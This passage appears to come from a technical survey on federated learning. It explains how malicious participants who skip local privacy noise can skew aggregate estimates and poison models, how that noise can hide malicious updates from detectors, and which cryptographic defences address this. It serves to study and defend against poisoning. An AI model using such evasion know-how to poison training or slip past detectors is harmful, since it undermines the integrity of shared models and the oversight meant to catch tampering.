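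Now suppose 100 people whose true answer is no want to raise the estimate. If they lie but let the device randomise their answer, they produce about ten extra "yes" messages, and the estimate rises by one percentage point. If they skip the randomisation and always send "yes", they produce about 55 extra messages, and the estimate rises by 5.5 points. Stronger privacy makes this worse because the server has to multiply by a larger number. Cheu and colleagues prove that every local method with one round of messages has this weakness. Federated training takes many rounds, so their theorem doesn't directly cover it.

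The certificates of Xie and colleagues depend on the same assumption. Those that cover whole participants assume that a trusted server adds the noise, while those that cover single examples assume that even attackers follow the privacy protocol. Xie and colleagues argue that the second assumption is realistic because devices often run a fixed program. That may be true for an ordinary user who feeds bad data into an app, but not for someone who has taken control of the device. They leave the case where attackers skip the noise to future work. Li and colleagues found that noise can also hide malicious updates from detectors, and that attackers who ignore the protocol can regain high success rates.

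Central noise avoids the problem, but the participants must then trust the server with their updates. Cheu and colleagues suggest checking that each device randomises its messages, or using cryptography to get the effect of central noise without a trusted server. Gu and colleagues built a system that takes the cryptographic approach. The participants generate the noise jointly, and the protocol guarantees its integrity as long as most of them are honest. Malicious participants can still poison their own data, but they can't leave out the noise. The system held up well in tests against attackers who tried to stop the model from learning at all, though those tests did not include backdoors.
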